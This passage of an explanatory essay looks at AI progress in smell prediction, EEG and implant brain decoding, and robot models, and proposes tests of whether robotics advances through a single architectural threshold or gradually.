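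Research on smell has a good model but little data and no sensor comparable to a camera. In 2023 a team from Google, the Monell Chemical Senses Center and other institutions published the principal odor map, a network that predicts from a molecule's atoms and bonds how well words such as "fruity" or "smoky" describe its smell. The team trained it on about 5,000 molecules from perfume catalogues and tested it on 400 new ones, which 15 trained people also smelled and rated. For just over half of the molecules that the team could assess reliably, the network's prediction was closer to the panel's average rating than the typical panellist's rating was.

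This makes a computer roughly as good as one trained person at describing the smell of a single known molecule. A machine that grades fruit has to detect an unknown mixture of many molecules in the air, whereas the odor map has no sensor and starts from a chemical formula. The map's training set was 240 times smaller than the one for AlexNet's contest, and its labels were less certain, since trained people often disagree about a smell.

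The network used an established design for molecules, so architecture is probably not the main bottleneck. If someone built a cheap sensor that reliably identified mixtures, companies could start recording smells in large numbers, which would bring smell closer to where vision was before ImageNet.

The sensor is the clearest limit for brain signals. EEG electrodes sit on the scalp, and the skull blurs the signals from billions of cells beneath them. Zyphra's ZUNA helps repair recordings by reconstructing the signals of missing or noisy electrodes. Its developers pooled about 200 public datasets to train it, which addresses the problem of scattered data. LaBraM, a 2024 model, learned from about 2,500 hours of EEG by predicting hidden parts of the signal, much as wav2vec 2.0 does with speech, but neither it nor ZUNA turns thoughts into text.

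Meta's Brain2Qwerty experiment in 2025 compared two sensors more directly. Volunteers typed sentences from memory while the team recorded their brain activity, and a network reconstructed the text from the recordings. It got 67% of characters wrong with EEG and 32% wrong with MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and needs a shielded room. The recordings came from different sessions, but a gap this large is strong evidence that the sensor made the difference.

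Brain implants have gone further. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who had largely lost his speech to motor neurone disease. Using 256 electrodes in his brain, their system identified with about 97% accuracy the words he was trying to say. It used a recurrent network instead of a transformer, which suggests that better access to the signal mattered more than the newest architecture.

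Thought-to-text data is also hard to label. A speech transcript can be checked against the recording, but there is no independent record of what a person was thinking. Both experiments avoided this problem by asking people to type or say known sentences. More EEG data may still produce useful medical tools, but it is much less likely to make scalp recordings as detailed as those from implants.

### What counts as one architecture

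The threshold claim pairs each modality with an architecture, but robot models no longer fit that pairing well. Most of π0.7 is Gemma3, a 4-billion-parameter Google model that already handled images and text. Physical Intelligence added an 860-million-parameter transformer that produces movements. EgoScale has a similar structure, with small extra layers that translate between the shared network and each kind of robot hand.

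Robot control is also less of a separate modality than speech was. A robot uses vision to find a cup, language to understand which cup the user wants, and information about its own joints to move towards it, so progress in vision and language carries over. A touch sensor could become one more input to the same network, especially if it produces images, as GelSight does.

The transformer appeared in 2017, so even if it counts as the one architecture behind all of this, the date for robots would still depend on data, sensors, hands and training methods. Counting every robot model as a new architecture doesn't identify a single threshold either, since several companies would then have different architectures improving at the same time.

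The threshold claim would still be useful if a genuinely different design made many tasks possible at once. Forecasters can look for that with tests such as these:

| Test | Favours the threshold claim | Favours the gradual view |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the same unseen tasks over successive models | Most tasks leap together after a change of design | Success rises from model to model with similar designs |
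| An older design retrained on the newest data | It falls far short however much compute it gets | It recovers most of the gain |
| Jobs that customers pay robots to do | Many kinds of job become worthwhile soon after one design appears | Jobs become worthwhile at different times over several years |
| Results from rival designs | One design stays well ahead for years | Several designs reach similar results within a year or two |

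The unseen tasks should stay secret and fixed, and an outside laboratory should run them. Otherwise, a company can train on similar tasks or choose the ones that suit its robot. Scores should include partial credit as well as complete successes, because all-or-nothing marking can make gradual progress look sudden.

Retraining an older design would be the most informative test but is the least likely to happen, because companies rarely use large amounts of compute on old models or share their data with rivals. Testing Brooks's argument would cost much less. A laboratory could take the robot that succeeds 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in, and retrain the same network with touch data as an extra input. If its success rate at screwing in a bulb rose close to 92%, that would show that the network had lacked touch data and could use it without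 a new architecture.
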